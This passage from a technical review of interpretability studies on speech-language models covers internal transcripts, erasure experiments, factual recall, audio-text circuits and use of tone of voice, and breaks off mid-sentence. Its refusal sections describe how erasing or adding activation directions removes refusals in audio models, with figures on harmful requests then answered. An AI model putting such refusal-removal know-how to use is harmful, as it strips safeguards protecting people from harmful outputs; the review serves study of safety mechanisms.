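The decoded text worked as well as a real transcript for identifying topics, because a few keywords such as "football" or "stocks" are enough. On sentiment, the second Llama was barely better than chance, while Ultravox was right 84 percent of the time. Ultravox must therefore have used information that the decoded text didn't contain. That information could still be verbal, such as a "not" that the logit lens missed.

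Most of the shortfall on emotion seems to come from the poor quality of the decoded text, as it does on sentiment. Billa treats the low emotion score as a negative control, on the grounds that no text can convey tone of voice. But the Whisper cascade also had only text to work with, and its agreement with Ultravox in the table was 0.56.

Even the success on topics doesn't show that Ultravox relies on this text. Another model can reach the same answer from the decoded words, but Ultravox might reach it from other activations. Billa used erasure to test this.

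### What did erasure remove?

The experiment used LEACE, a method that makes the smallest linear change to activations after which no linear classifier can recover a chosen concept. Billa applied it at nine layers at once. In the condition labelled "text", the erased concept was the first word of the recording, which had 159 possible values. Other conditions removed character sequences, character counts, or pitch and loudness. As a control, Billa removed 159 random directions from the roughly 4,096 in each activation. These are the accuracies for Ultravox, with the score that uniform guessing would give:

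| Information erased | AG News | SST-2 | CommonsenseQA | MELD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 82.9% | 86.1% | 70.4% | 40.8% |
| First word ("text") | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Character sequences | 9.0% | 63.8% | 44.9% | 3.1% |
| Character counts | 5.9% | 19.4% | 19.6% | 3.1% |
| Pitch and loudness | 70.0% | 70.4% | 50.8% | 37.7% |
| 159 random directions | 78.9% | 84.6% | 58.6% | 18.9% |
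| *Uniform guessing* | *25%* | *50%* | *20%* | *14%* |

Qwen2-Audio fell to 0.0 percent on every task in the "text" condition. Billa concludes that both models need their text representations to perform the tasks.

The zeros are too low to support that conclusion. SST-2 has only two answers, so a model that had lost the transcript but could still give one of them would be right about half the time. To score zero, a model would have to either choose the wrong answer every time, which would require information about the right one, or write something the scoring didn't accept. The second is far more likely, and it would mean that erasure had destroyed the model's ability to answer, whether or not it also removed the transcript.

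Billa kept the erasure running while the model wrote its reply, so that the model couldn't recover the lost information from untouched layers. But a language model also has to represent words to write "positive" or "negative", and the eraser removed directions that distinguish words, so it could plausibly have impaired the model's ability to write its answer. Billa had already switched off an earlier setting, which subtracted an average computed from audio positions, because it made the models collapse during generation.

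The random control doesn't rule this out. Random erasure lowered Ultravox's scores by only 4.0 points on topics and 1.5 on sentiment, which Billa takes as proof that the collapse was specific to text. But 159 random directions out of 4,096 contain, on average, about 4 percent of an activation's variance, and the directions that best separate words may contain much more. A fairer control would remove an equal amount of variance.

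Erasing random directions cut Ultravox's emotion accuracy on MELD from 40.8 to 18.9 percent and Qwen2-Audio's from 43.5 to 19.1 percent. Erasing pitch and loudness lowered Qwen2-Audio's accuracy to 25.5 percent, a smaller drop, and Billa suggests that the model may partly use acoustic information. The comparison is uneven because the random condition removed 159 directions and the acoustic condition removed two. Without a control that removes two random directions, we can learn little from the acoustic drop about whether the model uses tone of voice.

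The row for character sequences may be the most useful. After that erasure, Ultravox still scored above guessing on sentiment and commonsense questions, so it was evidently still producing answers. Its scores fell by 22 and 26 points, compared with 2 and 12 after random erasure. This is reasonable evidence that something related to spelling contributes to the answers. However, the drops are smaller than a collapse to zero, and the 9.0 percent score on AG News suggests that this eraser also interfered with answering on at least one task.

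A cleaner version of the experiment would erase only at the audio positions and report how many replies were valid. It would also apply the same erasure to typed questions, because if the model fails on those too, the erasure has removed more than its transcript. Activation patching would be better still. For example, if someone asks aloud for the capital of Peru, swapping in the internal state for "Chile" should change the answer from Lima to Santiago. This test is closer to the factual recall work covered in the next section.

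### Signs of a transcript in models that generate speech

Other researchers have since found readable words in models that produce speech tokens as well as take them in. *Interleaved Speech Language Models Latently Work In Text* (Sternberg, Maimon and Adi, 2026) studied models trained on sentences that alternate between phrases in audio tokens and phrases in written words. The models were never trained to transcribe recordings.

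In a version built on Llama 3.2-3B, the logit lens favoured speech tokens in the first two or three layers, text tokens up to about layer 25, and speech tokens again at the end. The lens's ten most likely candidates included the spoken word for 62 percent of words, and for 72 percent in natural recordings. Two other decoding methods also recovered the spoken words far more often than control words of similar frequency. The measure is lenient, since a word counts if it appears at any layer and at any point while the speaker is saying it. Some mistakes were similar-sounding words or the part of a word spoken so far, such as "line" for "lime" and "king" midway through "kingdom".

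The team also trained variants to find out what produces the effect. A text-pretrained model trained on alternating sentences scored 49 percent. The score fell to 4 percent without the alternating sentences and to 2 percent without text pretraining. Too many alternating sentences also removed the effect, with a score under 3 percent when they made up five-sixths of the training data. Training a language model on speech therefore does not always produce an internal transcript. Moshi was trained on a different mixture, so these results do not show whether its backbone transcribes the user.

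Sternberg and colleagues did no interventions, and they state that their results don't establish that the models use the internal transcript. They found that for the spoken prompt "The capital of the United Kingdom is", "London" became readable in the middle layers although nobody had said it. Models with a higher rate of readable words also tended to show better factual knowledge from speech, with a rank correlation of 0.70. But the transcript did not consistently appear before the prediction, as it would in a cascade.

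A vector can also resemble text without being a transcript. Hsu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Is Text All You Need?*, built an adapter whose every output is a weighted average of 16 text-token vectors from the language model's own vocabulary. The model still recognised emotions with 84 percent accuracy. A probe given only the identities of the selected tokens identified the emotion 63 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for always guessing the most common emotion. The selected tokens almost never included words such as "angry", and were mostly unrelated word fragments that the adapter had learned to use as a code. Researchers who find tokens in a speech model's activations should therefore check that the tokens match the spoken words before calling them a transcript.

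### Why do spoken questions get worse answers?

Speech models usually answer spoken questions worse than written ones, which shouldn't happen if they simply read an accurate internal transcript. In *Closing the Gap Between Text and Speech Understanding in LLMs*, Cuervo, Seto and colleagues (2025) define the text-speech understanding gap as the drop in performance from the original text model given text to the speech-adapted model given the equivalent speech.

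They separate two possible causes. Forgetting, $F$, is how far speech training has changed the model's predictions on text. Misalignment, $M$, is how far the adapted model's predictions differ between text and equivalent speech:

$$F = \sum D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(Q(w \mid \text{text}) \,\|\, P(w \mid \text{text})\big), \qquad M = \sum D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(w \mid \text{text}) \,\|\, P(w \mid \text{speech})\big).$$

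Here $Q$ is the original text model, $P$ is the adapted one, $w$ is the next token, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much two probability distributions differ. The team trained many variants of Qwen2.5-3B with different objectives and amounts of data. Misalignment explained 75 percent of the variation in their scores on spoken benchmarks, and forgetting explained only about 5 percent of the remaining variation. So the variants had mostly kept the backbone's text abilities, but they didn't use them for speech as they did for text.

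The training objective mattered a great deal. Misalignment grew with more data when the team trained on ordinary speech collections with the usual next-token objective, but it fell when they trained the model to imitate the original text model's predictions. Ultravox's developers also trained by imitation, and *Minimizing Modality Gap from the Input Side* (2026) lists several other projects that did. We should therefore expect findings about text models to carry over best to speech models trained this way.

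Xiang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Modality Gap*, found that in deeper layers the activation vectors for speech and text increasingly pointed in the same direction but differed more in size. Hsu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Alignment without Functional Equivalence*, tried a fix similar to rescaling the speech vectors, adjusting the mean and spread of Qwen2.5-Omni's speech activations to match those for text. Accuracy on a set of reasoning problems fell from 62.3 to 46.8 percent when they did this at the input, and to 61.2 percent when they did it at the last layer.

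Results from Qwen2.5-Omni are the strongest challenge to the idea that a speech model is a cascade inside. Representations of spoken and written questions became similar in the middle layers, as that idea predicts. But in the last six layers, the model's preference for the correct answer over the alternatives often differed between speech and writing. Of 1,000 reasoning problems, the model solved 233 only in writing and 107 only in speech, so the outcome depended on the form of the question for about a third of them.

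An ordinary cascade didn't reproduce these results either. On the reasoning problems, Qwen2.5-Omni scored 72.7 percent from the original text, 67.4 from a recogniser's transcript and 59.9 from speech. On a spoken test of general knowledge, it scored higher from speech (70.2 percent) than from the transcript (59.2), and highest from the original text (73.5). The transcript score may partly reflect how the transcripts presented the answer options, so the gap between speech and transcript isn't a clean measure of what the model gained from hearing the question.

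Speech lowered reasoning accuracy mainly on certain tasks. Accuracy on following directions was the same in speech and text. On problems about who in a chain of people is lying, it fell from 89.6 percent in text to 52.0 percent in speech, which is close to chance. A speech recogniser got fewer than 5 percent of words wrong across the reasoning set, so misheard words are unlikely to explain most of the drop.

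The length of the audio may be part of the explanation. When choosing its answer, Qwen2.5-Omni spread its attention across more positions for speech than for text. Hsu, Tian and colleagues took 178 problems that the model solved when given as text but not as speech, and played the recordings 1.2 times faster. The model then solved 61 of them, including 50 of the 123 that a recogniser had transcribed correctly. Overall accuracy rose by only 2.2 points, because faster playback also caused new mistakes. The team separately sharpened the model's attention to speech in its last layers, which made it favour one answer more strongly, whether or not that answer was right.

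For a group that starts with the backbone, the most valuable test cases are problems a model solves in speech or text but not both. Researchers who stop at the middle layers, or use only questions the model answers correctly in both forms, could find a readable transcript but miss the point at which speech and text diverge. Ultravox is a good first subject because its language model is unchanged. Qwen2.5-Omni is a harder but more informative second subject because its developers retrained the backbone.

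## Do mechanisms found with text input also work with spoken input?

A speech model could turn a spoken question into something like words and still use different internal parts to answer it than it would for a typed question. Researchers have already traced many behaviours of text models to particular layers, positions and directions, and a team that starts with the text backbone hopes to reuse those results. Two detailed studies from 2026, one on how a model recalls facts and the other on how models refuse harmful requests, tested whether such results also hold for spoken input. At first sight, their findings conflict.

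### Factual recall in SpiritLM

A text model completes "Windows Media Player is developed by" with "Microsoft". Earlier work on text models traced this kind of factual recall largely to feed-forward modules in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject (here, "Player"). In *Do Factual Recall Mechanisms Carry over from Text to Speech*, Modica, Landin and colleagues looked for the same pattern in SpiritLM, a model made by training the text model Llama 2 on sequences that mix text with discrete speech tokens. SpiritLM can produce speech, but the team studied only its written answers.

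The team used activation patching, and corrupted each prompt by adding noise to the vectors for the subject. With $P$ as the probability of the right answer,

$$TE = P_{\text{clean}} - P_{\text{noisy}}, \qquad IE = P_{\text{restored}} - P_{\text{noisy}}.$$

The total effect, $TE$, measures how much the answer depends on the subject. The indirect effect, $IE$, measures how much of the answer a single component restores. To find the subject in a recording, the team used a forced aligner, software that matches a transcript to times in the audio.

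SpiritLM behaved almost exactly like Llama 2 on typed prompts, with strong effects in the same places, so speech training had left the text mechanism intact. With spoken prompts, the effects were much weaker and spread over more layers, although a faint signal remained around the subject. The team concludes that the recall mechanism carries over only partially to speech.

The master's thesis behind the study changes how we should read this result. Modica and Landin (2025), in *Locating and interpreting factual association in Speech Language Models*, give the total effects:

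| Model and input | Prompts | Average total effect |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, typed | 754 | 51.0% |
| SpiritLM, typed | 754 | 49.0% |
| SpiritLM, spoken | The same 754 | 1.9% |
| SpiritLM, spoken | 70 that it answers correctly from speech | 16.9% |

The team chose the 754 prompts because SpiritLM answered them correctly from text. It completed 73.86 percent of typed prompts correctly but only 11.00 percent of spoken ones, and across the whole collection it gave the right spoken answer an average probability of 1.76 percent. Noise can't remove probability that the model never assigned, so a total effect of 1.9 percent is probably close to the largest possible. This small effect shows that SpiritLM seldom recalls these facts from speech, but it is little evidence of how the model recalls them when it succeeds.

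The 70 prompts that SpiritLM does answer from speech are a fairer test. On these, the total effect rose to 16.9 percent, but the effects of single components stayed small. This may be because the team restored activations one token at a time. An average prompt took up 10 tokens as text and 63 as speech, so restoring one token of the subject can bring back a whole word in text but only a fragment of a word in speech. Restoring all of the subject's speech tokens together would be a better comparison.

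The speech input could also have weakened recall before the backbone could use its mechanism. The voices were synthetic, and when the team checked them with a small version of Whisper, 19 percent of the words were transcribed incorrectly. The team attributes this to the difficulty of transcribing proper names. Some of those errors are surely Whisper's own, but the subject of a factual prompt is usually a proper name, and a model that misrecognizes "Eavan Boland" cannot retrieve her birthplace. Discrete speech tokens also lose some of the information that distinguishes one meaning from another.

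Misheard names may be only part of the explanation. In models trained on similar mixed sequences, Sternberg and colleagues could recover the word currently being spoken more easily than the next word or the final answer. The difficulty may therefore lie in getting from a recognised name to the fact about it. Researchers could test this by copying the subject's activations from a typed run into a spoken run. If "Microsoft" then became likely, the recall mechanism would be working but receiving faulty input from the spoken subject.

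### Refusal in five audio-language models

Audio-language models are built on a text backbone that developers have usually already trained to refuse harmful requests. In *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, Foo and Lee (2026) investigated whether refusing a spoken request depends on this backbone or on the audio components in front of it. They took 588 harmful requests from text safety benchmarks, had software read them aloud, and paired each with a benign request on the same subject. At the adapter and several backbone layers, they fitted a direction that separates harmful from benign requests and measured how much the model's inclination to refuse depended on that direction.

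Their measure uses only the first token of the answer. A refusal tends to open with a word such as "Sorry" and a compliant answer with a word such as "Sure", so they compared the scores $z_t$ of a fixed set of refusal openers $R$ with those of a set of compliance openers $C$:

$$G = \log \sum_{t \in R} e^{z_t} - \log \sum_{t \in C} e^{z_t}.$$

A higher $G$ means the model is more inclined to refuse. In Qwen2.5-Omni, erasing the direction at layer 16 lowered the average $G$ by 7.10, from 6.85 to -0.25, on categories of harm not used to fit the direction. The odds in favour of a refusal opener fell from roughly 940 to 1 to about even. Erasing the equivalent direction at the adapter changed $G$ by -0.013, no more than erasing a random direction did.

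The other models showed the same contrast between the backbone and the adapter. A dash marks a value that Foo and Lee don't report. The size of the Audio Flamingo 3 figure can't be compared with the others because Foo and Lee fitted and tested that model's direction on the same prompts.

| Model | Change in $G$ at a mid-to-late backbone layer | Change in $G$ at the adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | -7.10 | -0.013 |
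| Ultravox | -7.69 | +0.40 |
| DeSTA2.5-Audio | -6.03 | -0.07 |
| Voxtral Mini | -5.56 | -0.004 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | -4.22 | – |

The audio matters even though the effects at the adapter are tiny. When Foo and Lee replaced the audio encoder's whole output with zeros, $G$ fell by 4.7. Each adapter vector covers less time than most words take, and harmfulness is a property of a whole request, so we should expect a harmfulness direction to matter only after the backbone has combined many vectors. Foo and Lee tested only single directions and small subspaces at the adapter, so a mechanism spread across many positions there remains possible.

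Probe accuracy alone would have suggested the wrong layer for intervention. At layer 8 of Qwen2.5-Omni, the fitted direction separated harmful from benign requests almost perfectly, but erasing it there changed $G$ by only -0.10.

The figure of -7.10 at layer 16 overstates how much of the effect comes from harmful content. The harmful requests were naturally worded and the benign ones came from templates, so the direction could partly separate writing styles. When Foo and Lee refitted the direction with naturally worded benign requests, the effect shrank to -1.79 at layer 16, about a quarter of its original size, and was -0.03 at layer 8. We can therefore be reasonably confident that the effect is stronger at layer 16 than at layer 8, but much less confident about its size.

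The first token also doesn't reliably predict the rest of the answer. Similar changes in $G$ altered many of Qwen2.5-Omni's written answers, few of Ultravox's and none of DeSTA2.5-Audio's. The experiment therefore locates something that the choice of first token depends on, but Foo and Lee state that it doesn't show where the model determines whether to refuse.

### The transfer ratio

Foo and Lee also fitted a direction using typed versions of the requests, which went straight to the backbone, and then tested it on spoken requests. We can express the result as a transfer ratio:

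$$T_{\text{text} \to \text{speech}} = \frac{\Delta G_{\text{speech}}(r_{\text{text}})}{\Delta G_{\text{speech}}(r_{\text{speech}})}.$$

The numerator is the change in $G$ on spoken requests after erasing $r_{\text{text}}$, the direction fitted on text. The denominator is the change after erasing $r_{\text{speech}}$, the direction fitted on speech. A ratio of 1 means that erasing the text direction changes $G$ as much as erasing the speech direction, and a ratio of 0 means that erasing the text direction has no effect.

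At layer 16 of Qwen2.5-Omni, the ratio was 0.99 from text to speech and 0.73 from speech to text. The speech direction may include differences in sound that typed requests lack, which would explain why it works less well on them. The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.76, where 1 would mean identical, so a researcher who compared only their angles would have underestimated how well the text direction transfers.

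This is the best evidence so far for starting with the backbone. For this behaviour and this model, a team could have found the direction using only typed prompts, and it would have worked almost as well on spoken ones.

However, the ratio, like the effects it compares, may partly reflect sensitivity to wording, because the typed and spoken requests both differ in whether their wording is templated or natural. Foo and Lee give the ratio only for the templated comparison, and the smaller effect of -1.79 might transfer better or worse.

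The transfer did not depend entirely on identical words. On 47 heavily paraphrased spoken requests, erasing the direction had 75 percent of the effect it had on the original wording. The contrast between layer 16 and the adapter also held in three other synthetic voices. No human recordings were tested, and every clip was a plain reading of a written request. The result therefore applies to requests whose harm is in the words. A threat that depends on how someone says it could work quite differently.

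### Why did directions from speech fail in SARSteer?

Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SARSteer*, conclude that speech activations are unsuitable for safety steering, which seems to contradict Foo and Lee's conclusion. They wanted audio-language models to refuse more harmful requests, and they began by adding directions computed from spoken requests. In Qwen2-Audio, the two directions they tried instead raised the share of harmful requests that the model answered from 51.6 percent to 84.0 percent and 90.8 percent. Both directions also raised this share in Kimi-Audio, Qwen2.5-Omni and Qwen3-Omni, and only one of them lowered it in Voxtral.

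The sign of the first direction explains much of its effect. Lin, Li and colleagues subtracted the average activation for harmful requests from the average for safe ones, so their vector points from harmful to safe. Foo and Lee's direction points the other way, and adding it to benign requests raised $G$ by 7.24. Adding a vector that points towards "safe" should make the later layers process a harmful request more like a safe one, so we would expect the model to refuse less often. As expected, the share of harmful requests that Qwen3-Omni answered rose from 7.2 to 62.8 percent. Lin, Li and colleagues describe the speech directions as noise, but this rise looks more like the effect of a direction that works in reverse. Testing a random direction of the same size would settle the question.

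The second direction is harder to explain. It points from harmful requests the model answered to ones it refused, so adding it should strengthen refusal. Models refuse some topics more readily than others, so this direction may have tracked topic instead of refusal. Qwen3-Omni answered few harmful requests to begin with, so one side of the comparison probably had only a handful of examples. But Qwen2-Audio answered about half, so a shortage of examples can't explain the failure there. Foo and Lee didn't test Qwen2-Audio, and it may differ from their five models.

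Lin, Li and colleagues attribute the failure to how the activations are arranged. In Qwen2-Audio, harmful and safe recordings were already far apart in the early layers, whereas harmful and safe typed requests overlapped there and separated later. They support this with centred kernel alignment, a similarity score between two sets of activations, which was 0.06 between harmful and safe speech and 0.67 between harmful and safe text. But this score measures whether the requests within each group have a similar arrangement, not how far apart the groups are, because it subtracts each group's average first. Early separation doesn't rule out a useful direction either, since Foo and Lee could tell harmful from benign requests at every backbone layer they tested in Qwen2.5-Omni.

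The two teams also intervened differently. Foo and Lee mainly erased directions, while Lin, Li and colleagues added them. A model can depend on a direction for a behaviour without showing more of that behaviour when researchers strengthen the direction.

The method Lin, Li and colleagues finally adopted did work. They appended the written sentence "I cannot assist with that." to a spoken request, measured how the activations changed, and added a filtered version of that change during later conversations. The share of harmful requests answered fell from 51.6 to 10.8 percent in Qwen2-Audio and from 42.0 to 31.2 percent in Qwen2.5-Omni. They call the direction of this change text-derived, but both sides of the comparison included the recording, so the result doesn't show that a direction found with typed input alone transfers to speech.

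*Nudging Hidden States* (2026) tests transfer more cleanly. It fits a direction using only typed problems, by comparing prompts with and without an instruction to reason step by step, then applies that direction to spoken reasoning problems.

### Where do audio and text meet?

Findings from text input should transfer to speech most easily where the model has already combined the two kinds of input. Chen and colleagues looked for these points by patching only the text positions, one layer at a time. If this restored the right answer, information from the recording must have reached the text positions by that layer.

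The layers at which recovery rose differed widely between models. In Qwen-Audio and Qwen2-Audio, recovery stayed near zero through the early layers and rose sharply somewhere between layers 18 and 31. In two DeSTA models it rose gradually and levelled off after layer 15, and in Voxtral it peaked much earlier. So a layer number from one model is a poor guide to where to look in another. The questions were about emotion, gender, language and animal sounds, and information about the spoken words may reach the text positions at different layers.

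Glazer, Aharon and Fetaya (2026), in *Are Audio-Language Models Listening?*, found a similar location in Qwen2-Audio with a different method. They examined its 1,024 attention heads, the components that let one position use information from others, and picked the 20 whose attention to the audio best predicted whether the model would answer correctly. All 20 were in nine of the layers between 14 and 26, a range that overlaps with the one Chen and colleagues identified.

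Cho, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Who Wins the Conflict?*, compared the components that handle the same task in typed and spoken form. They gave Qwen2-Audio and Ultravox a sentence such as "Stoppard has been married three times", followed by a question about it. For each kind of input they estimated how much every attention head and feed-forward neuron contributed, then kept the smallest set that preserved at least 80 percent of the performance. Such a set is called a circuit. This table shows how much the text and audio circuits overlapped, on a scale where 0 is the overlap expected by chance and 1 is a complete match:

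| Position in the input | Overlap |
|---|---|
| The sentence | About 0.01 in Qwen2-Audio, over 0.40 in Ultravox |
| The question | 0.54 to 0.68 across both models |
| The start of the answer | 0.66 to 0.89 across both models |

The models seem to process spoken and typed sentences with different components, but then answer questions about them with largely the same ones. Performance held up when Cho and colleagues swapped the text and audio circuits at the question or answer positions, but fell to near chance when they swapped them at the sentence positions.

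Ultravox was trained to respond to speech as it would to text, which is consistent with its greater overlap. But the swap at the sentence failed in Ultravox too, so an overlap of 0.40 doesn't mean the circuits are interchangeable.

These results may explain why the studies of recall and refusal seem to disagree. Factual recall depends heavily on activations at the subject. The subject lies within the spoken sentence, where typed and spoken input use different components. Foo and Lee fitted their refusal direction at the last position of the prompt, where typed and spoken input share most of their components. This explanation is still a hypothesis because the studies used different models. A team could test it by tracing factual recall and refusal in the same model, at both the spoken words and the final position.

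### When speech and text disagree

Most experiments give the model a recording along with written instructions, and the model may follow the text instead of the recording. Billa's *When Audio-LLMs Don't Listen* (2026) tested four models that answered 77 to 97 percent of questions correctly from audio alone. When a written text contradicted the recording, all four followed the text far more often than a cascade, which had to choose between two texts. Retraining the adapter didn't reduce this bias, but changing the language model's behaviour did, so Billa attributes it to the language model.

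Cho and colleagues traced the bias inside Qwen2-Audio and Ultravox. In one test, the written and spoken sentences differed by an adjective, and Qwen2-Audio's answer matched the audio 33 percent of the time. After the team disabled the text circuit at the text positions, that figure rose to 82 percent. They conclude that the text circuit suppresses the audio.

The experiment doesn't fully support that conclusion. The model had only two answers to choose from, so weakening the evidence for one would favour the other even if nothing had suppressed that answer. But the experiment does show that the spoken information is still present inside the model when it follows the text.

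Two other interventions strengthened the audio's influence instead of weakening the text's. Cho and colleagues copied activations at the audio positions from later layers into earlier ones, which raised the average share of answers that followed the audio from 30 to 46 percent in Qwen2-Audio and from 41 to 48 percent in Ultravox. Glazer, Aharon and Fetaya amplified the difference between hearing a recording and hearing silence, using the layers that contained their 20 heads. This raised Qwen2-Audio's accuracy on MMAU, a benchmark of audio understanding, from 49.20 to 57.25 percent, compared with a gain of about 2 points when they chose the heads at random. So the model had been making too little use of the audio, even when no text contradicted it.

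Some of the apparent text bias comes from the order of the inputs. Qwen2-Audio followed the text about 70 percent of the time when the text came last, but only about half the time when the audio came last. Ultravox favoured the text in either order. A team testing whether a mechanism transfers to speech should vary the order and include a condition with no competing text. Otherwise it could conclude that a model lacks the mechanism when the model is only ignoring the recording.

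### What does transfer depend on?

One condition for testing this is that the model can do the task from speech. SpiritLM mostly couldn't, so its weak signal is hard to interpret.

Another question is whether training has connected the sound to the concepts that the backbone learned from text. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026) test this most broadly for sound itself in *Uncovering Audio-Text Alignment in Large Audio-Language Models through Cross-Modal Concept Neurons*. For each of 24 labels, such as "happy", "female", "Korean" and "frog", they found the feed-forward neurons that responded most distinctively to matching recordings and those that did so to written descriptions such as "The speaker feels happy", then kept the neurons in both groups. They used the descriptions alone to compute a change in activation, and applied it to those neurons while the model processed a recording with a different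 label.

In Qwen2.5-Omni, changing the selected neurons made the model report the target label more often than changing random neurons did for 18 of the 24 labels. The count was 17 in Audio Flamingo 3 and only 7 in DeSTA2.5-Audio. DeSTA2.5-Audio's backbone stayed frozen during training, while the other two models' backbones were trained on audio. A frozen backbone may preserve what the model does with words but leave it with weaker links between sounds and concepts. But DeSTA2.5-Audio also receives a written transcript of any speech, which reveals the answer when the task is to identify the spoken language. The comparison can't separate these two explanations.

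The intervention may also affect the model's output more than its processing of the audio. Steering could make Qwen2.5-Omni answer "happy" for every silent recording, which suggests that activating the concept can be enough to produce the word. Lin, Yang and colleagues found that steering still worked when they changed only the audio positions, so the effect doesn't come solely from the written answer options. Steering is still weaker evidence about how the model processes audio than a test in which the answer has to come from the recording.

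The choice of measure also affects the result. When Lin, Yang and colleagues compared whole activation vectors by cosine similarity, a matching emotion, gender or language explained less than 2 percent of the variation. When they compared only the most distinctive neurons, matching labels explained between 9 and 92 percent. A team that finds little similarity between whole speech and text vectors could therefore give up on transfer too early.

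Similar conditions seem to apply to images and video. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini, 2026) found that refusal directions taken from text also work on images and video, but that success depends on the layer, the steering strength and how closely the model aligns the different kinds of input. Where the alignment was poor, steering pushed the model towards refusing harmless images and videos. Tests on speech therefore need harmless recordings as well as harmful ones.

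Averages can also hide large differences between questions. Hsu, Tian and colleagues followed the probability of the correct answer through the layers of Qwen2.5-Omni for four questions that the model had earlier answered correctly from text but not from speech. The final probability was 0.90 for text and 0.22 for speech on one question, 0.35 for text and 0.90 for speech on another, and about equal on the remaining two. A transfer ratio near 1 could likewise come from averaging questions where the text direction works too well with questions where it hardly works, so researchers should report the ratio's spread across questions along with its average.

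## Do models use the tone of voice they hear?

Factual recall and refusal depend mostly on words, so a team can study them with typed prompts and then check which results carry over to speech. Tone of voice has to be studied with audio because typed text doesn't capture it. In IViE, a collection of recordings covering six UK dialects, speakers read "He is on the lilo" once as a statement and once as a question. Without punctuation the two transcripts are identical, so only intonation distinguishes the question from the statement.

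If a model mistakes a spoken question for a statement because its encoder loses the rising pitch, it needs a better encoder. A better encoder won't help if the pitch reaches the language model, which still answers "statement".

### Three ways to miss a question

In *Represented but Ignored*, Peng and Nuchged separate three failures. The encoder and adapter may lose the tone (a perception failure). The language model may receive the tone but represent it as the wrong category (an interpretation failure). Or the language model may represent the tone correctly but give an answer that doesn't reflect it (an underuse failure). All three produce the same wrong answer, so accuracy alone doesn't show which one occurred.

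Peng and Nuchged looked for each failure in Qwen2.5-Omni, Audio Flamingo 3, DeSTA2.5-Audio and Microsoft's Phi-4-multimodal, using matched-content recordings from three collections. IViE supplied 430 clips of questions and statements. In CREMA-D and VESUS, actors read the same sentences in happy, sad, angry and neutral voices. DeSTA2.5-Audio's training data included CREMA-D, so they dropped that pairing, which left 11 combinations of model and collection.

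They first tested perception by training linear probes on the encoder and on the adapter's output. They trained the same probes on networks with random weights as a baseline, because even a random network passes on some acoustic information that a probe can use. On VESUS, probes at the adapter identified the emotion 69 to 72 percent of the time in three of the models, about 30 percentage points better than with random weights. In Phi-4-multimodal they identified it 42 percent of the time, no better than with random weights, although that model preserved the difference between questions and statements.

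Peng and Nuchged conclude that Phi-4-multimodal loses emotion before the adapter. This is consistent with the results on VESUS, where the encoder barely represented emotion at any layer. On CREMA-D, however, probe accuracy fell from 76 percent at the encoder's last layer to 54 percent at the adapter's output, so the adapter probably causes much of the loss there. Where the loss occurs matters to a developer deciding which component to retrain.

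Peng and Nuchged next tested for interpretation, using the logit lens to compare the scores of words such as "question" and "statement" at the position where the model is about to answer. They reported the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen question gets a higher "question" score than a randomly chosen statement. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. In 8 of the 11 combinations, the AUC reached at least 0.81 in a late layer, so the right category was readable there.

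### How far do the answers fall short?

To test for underuse, Peng and Nuchged compared three versions of each item. The baseline was a transcript with no mention of tone. The audio version was the recording. The reference was the transcript with a written cue, such as "with anger", which gives the answer away. They measured recall $R$, the share of clips in a category that the model labels correctly, and calculated how much of the distance from baseline to reference the audio covers:

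$$\text{recovery} = \frac{R_{\text{audio}} - R_{\text{baseline}}}{R_{\text{reference}} - R_{\text{baseline}}}.$$

On a supplementary collection of acted English speech, Audio Flamingo 3 had a recall of 0.207 from the bare transcript, 0.680 from audio and 0.991 with the written cue. Audio therefore raised recall by 0.473 and the written cue raised it by 0.784, a recovery of 60 percent. For Qwen2.5-Omni, the three recalls were 0.159, 0.371 and 0.970, a recovery of 26 percent.

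The table gives the recovery for the 11 main combinations, with the diagnosis that Peng and Nuchged reached from all three tests.

| Model | Question or statement (IViE) | Emotion (CREMA-D) | Emotion (VESUS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 36%, underuse | 48%, underuse | 24%, partly interpretation |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 31%, underuse | 23%, perception | 16%, perception |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 30%, underuse | 92%, close to reference | 43%, underuse |
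| DeSTA2.5-Audio | 0%, underuse | Excluded | 59%, underuse |

In 7 of the 11, the category could be read from the model's activations, but the model's answers fell well short of the reference. In the most extreme case, DeSTA2.5-Audio's activations separated questions from statements perfectly, but the model answered "statement" for every recording.

The word "ignored" in the title is a little strong for this result. An AUC measures whether the scores put clips in the right order, not whether each score falls on the right side of the threshold between two answers. A model could score every question above every statement and still answer "statement" each time if it is strongly biased towards that answer. DeSTA2.5-Audio may register the pitch, but too weakly to change its default answer.

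The case for underuse is also weaker for intonation than for emotion. Peng and Nuchged estimated how many bits a linear probe could extract from the same late layer. For Audio Flamingo 3 on IViE, they got 0.23 bits out of a possible 1, with a margin of error of 0.28, so the true value could be zero. One of the three IViE sentence pairs also differs in a word ("We live in Ealing" and "You live in Ealing?"), so a probe could distinguish that pair without using pitch.

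The reference is a very demanding standard, because a model that reads "with anger" only has to repeat the emotion. The adapter probe is a more modest standard. On VESUS, the probe was right 69 percent of the time for Audio Flamingo 3, whose own answers had a recall of 57 percent. The model still leaves some information unused by this standard, but the gap is 12 points, compared with more than half the available range under the reference.

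### Why pushing a model towards "angry" doesn't restore its hearing

Peng and Nuchged then steered each model with a difference-of-means direction between two categories, applied at the answer position in the layer where the category was most readable. This moved the answer scores as expected in all 18 combinations they tested. For Qwen2.5-Omni on CREMA-D, recall for angry clips rose from 37 percent to 76 percent, and to 100 percent when they doubled the steering strength.

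A model that answered "angry" to everything would also score 100 percent, so this result does not show that the intervention repaired the model. The intervention adds the same vector to every clip, so it pushes neutral recordings towards "angry" as well. Peng and Nuchged acknowledge that some neutral clips switched to "angry", and they describe the recovery as a directional bias.

Activation patching has a similar limit. Copying the answer-position state from an angry clip into a neutral one made "angry" more likely, and the reverse patch made it less likely. In Qwen2.5-Omni, though, the patch was at layer 26 of 28, where the state may already hold a nearly finished answer. The patches show that the state affects the output, but in this design a successful patch makes the model less accurate about the clip it is processing, because it moves the answer toward the other clip's tone.

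An intervention meant to restore hearing would have to amplify whatever the model has registered about each clip. One option is

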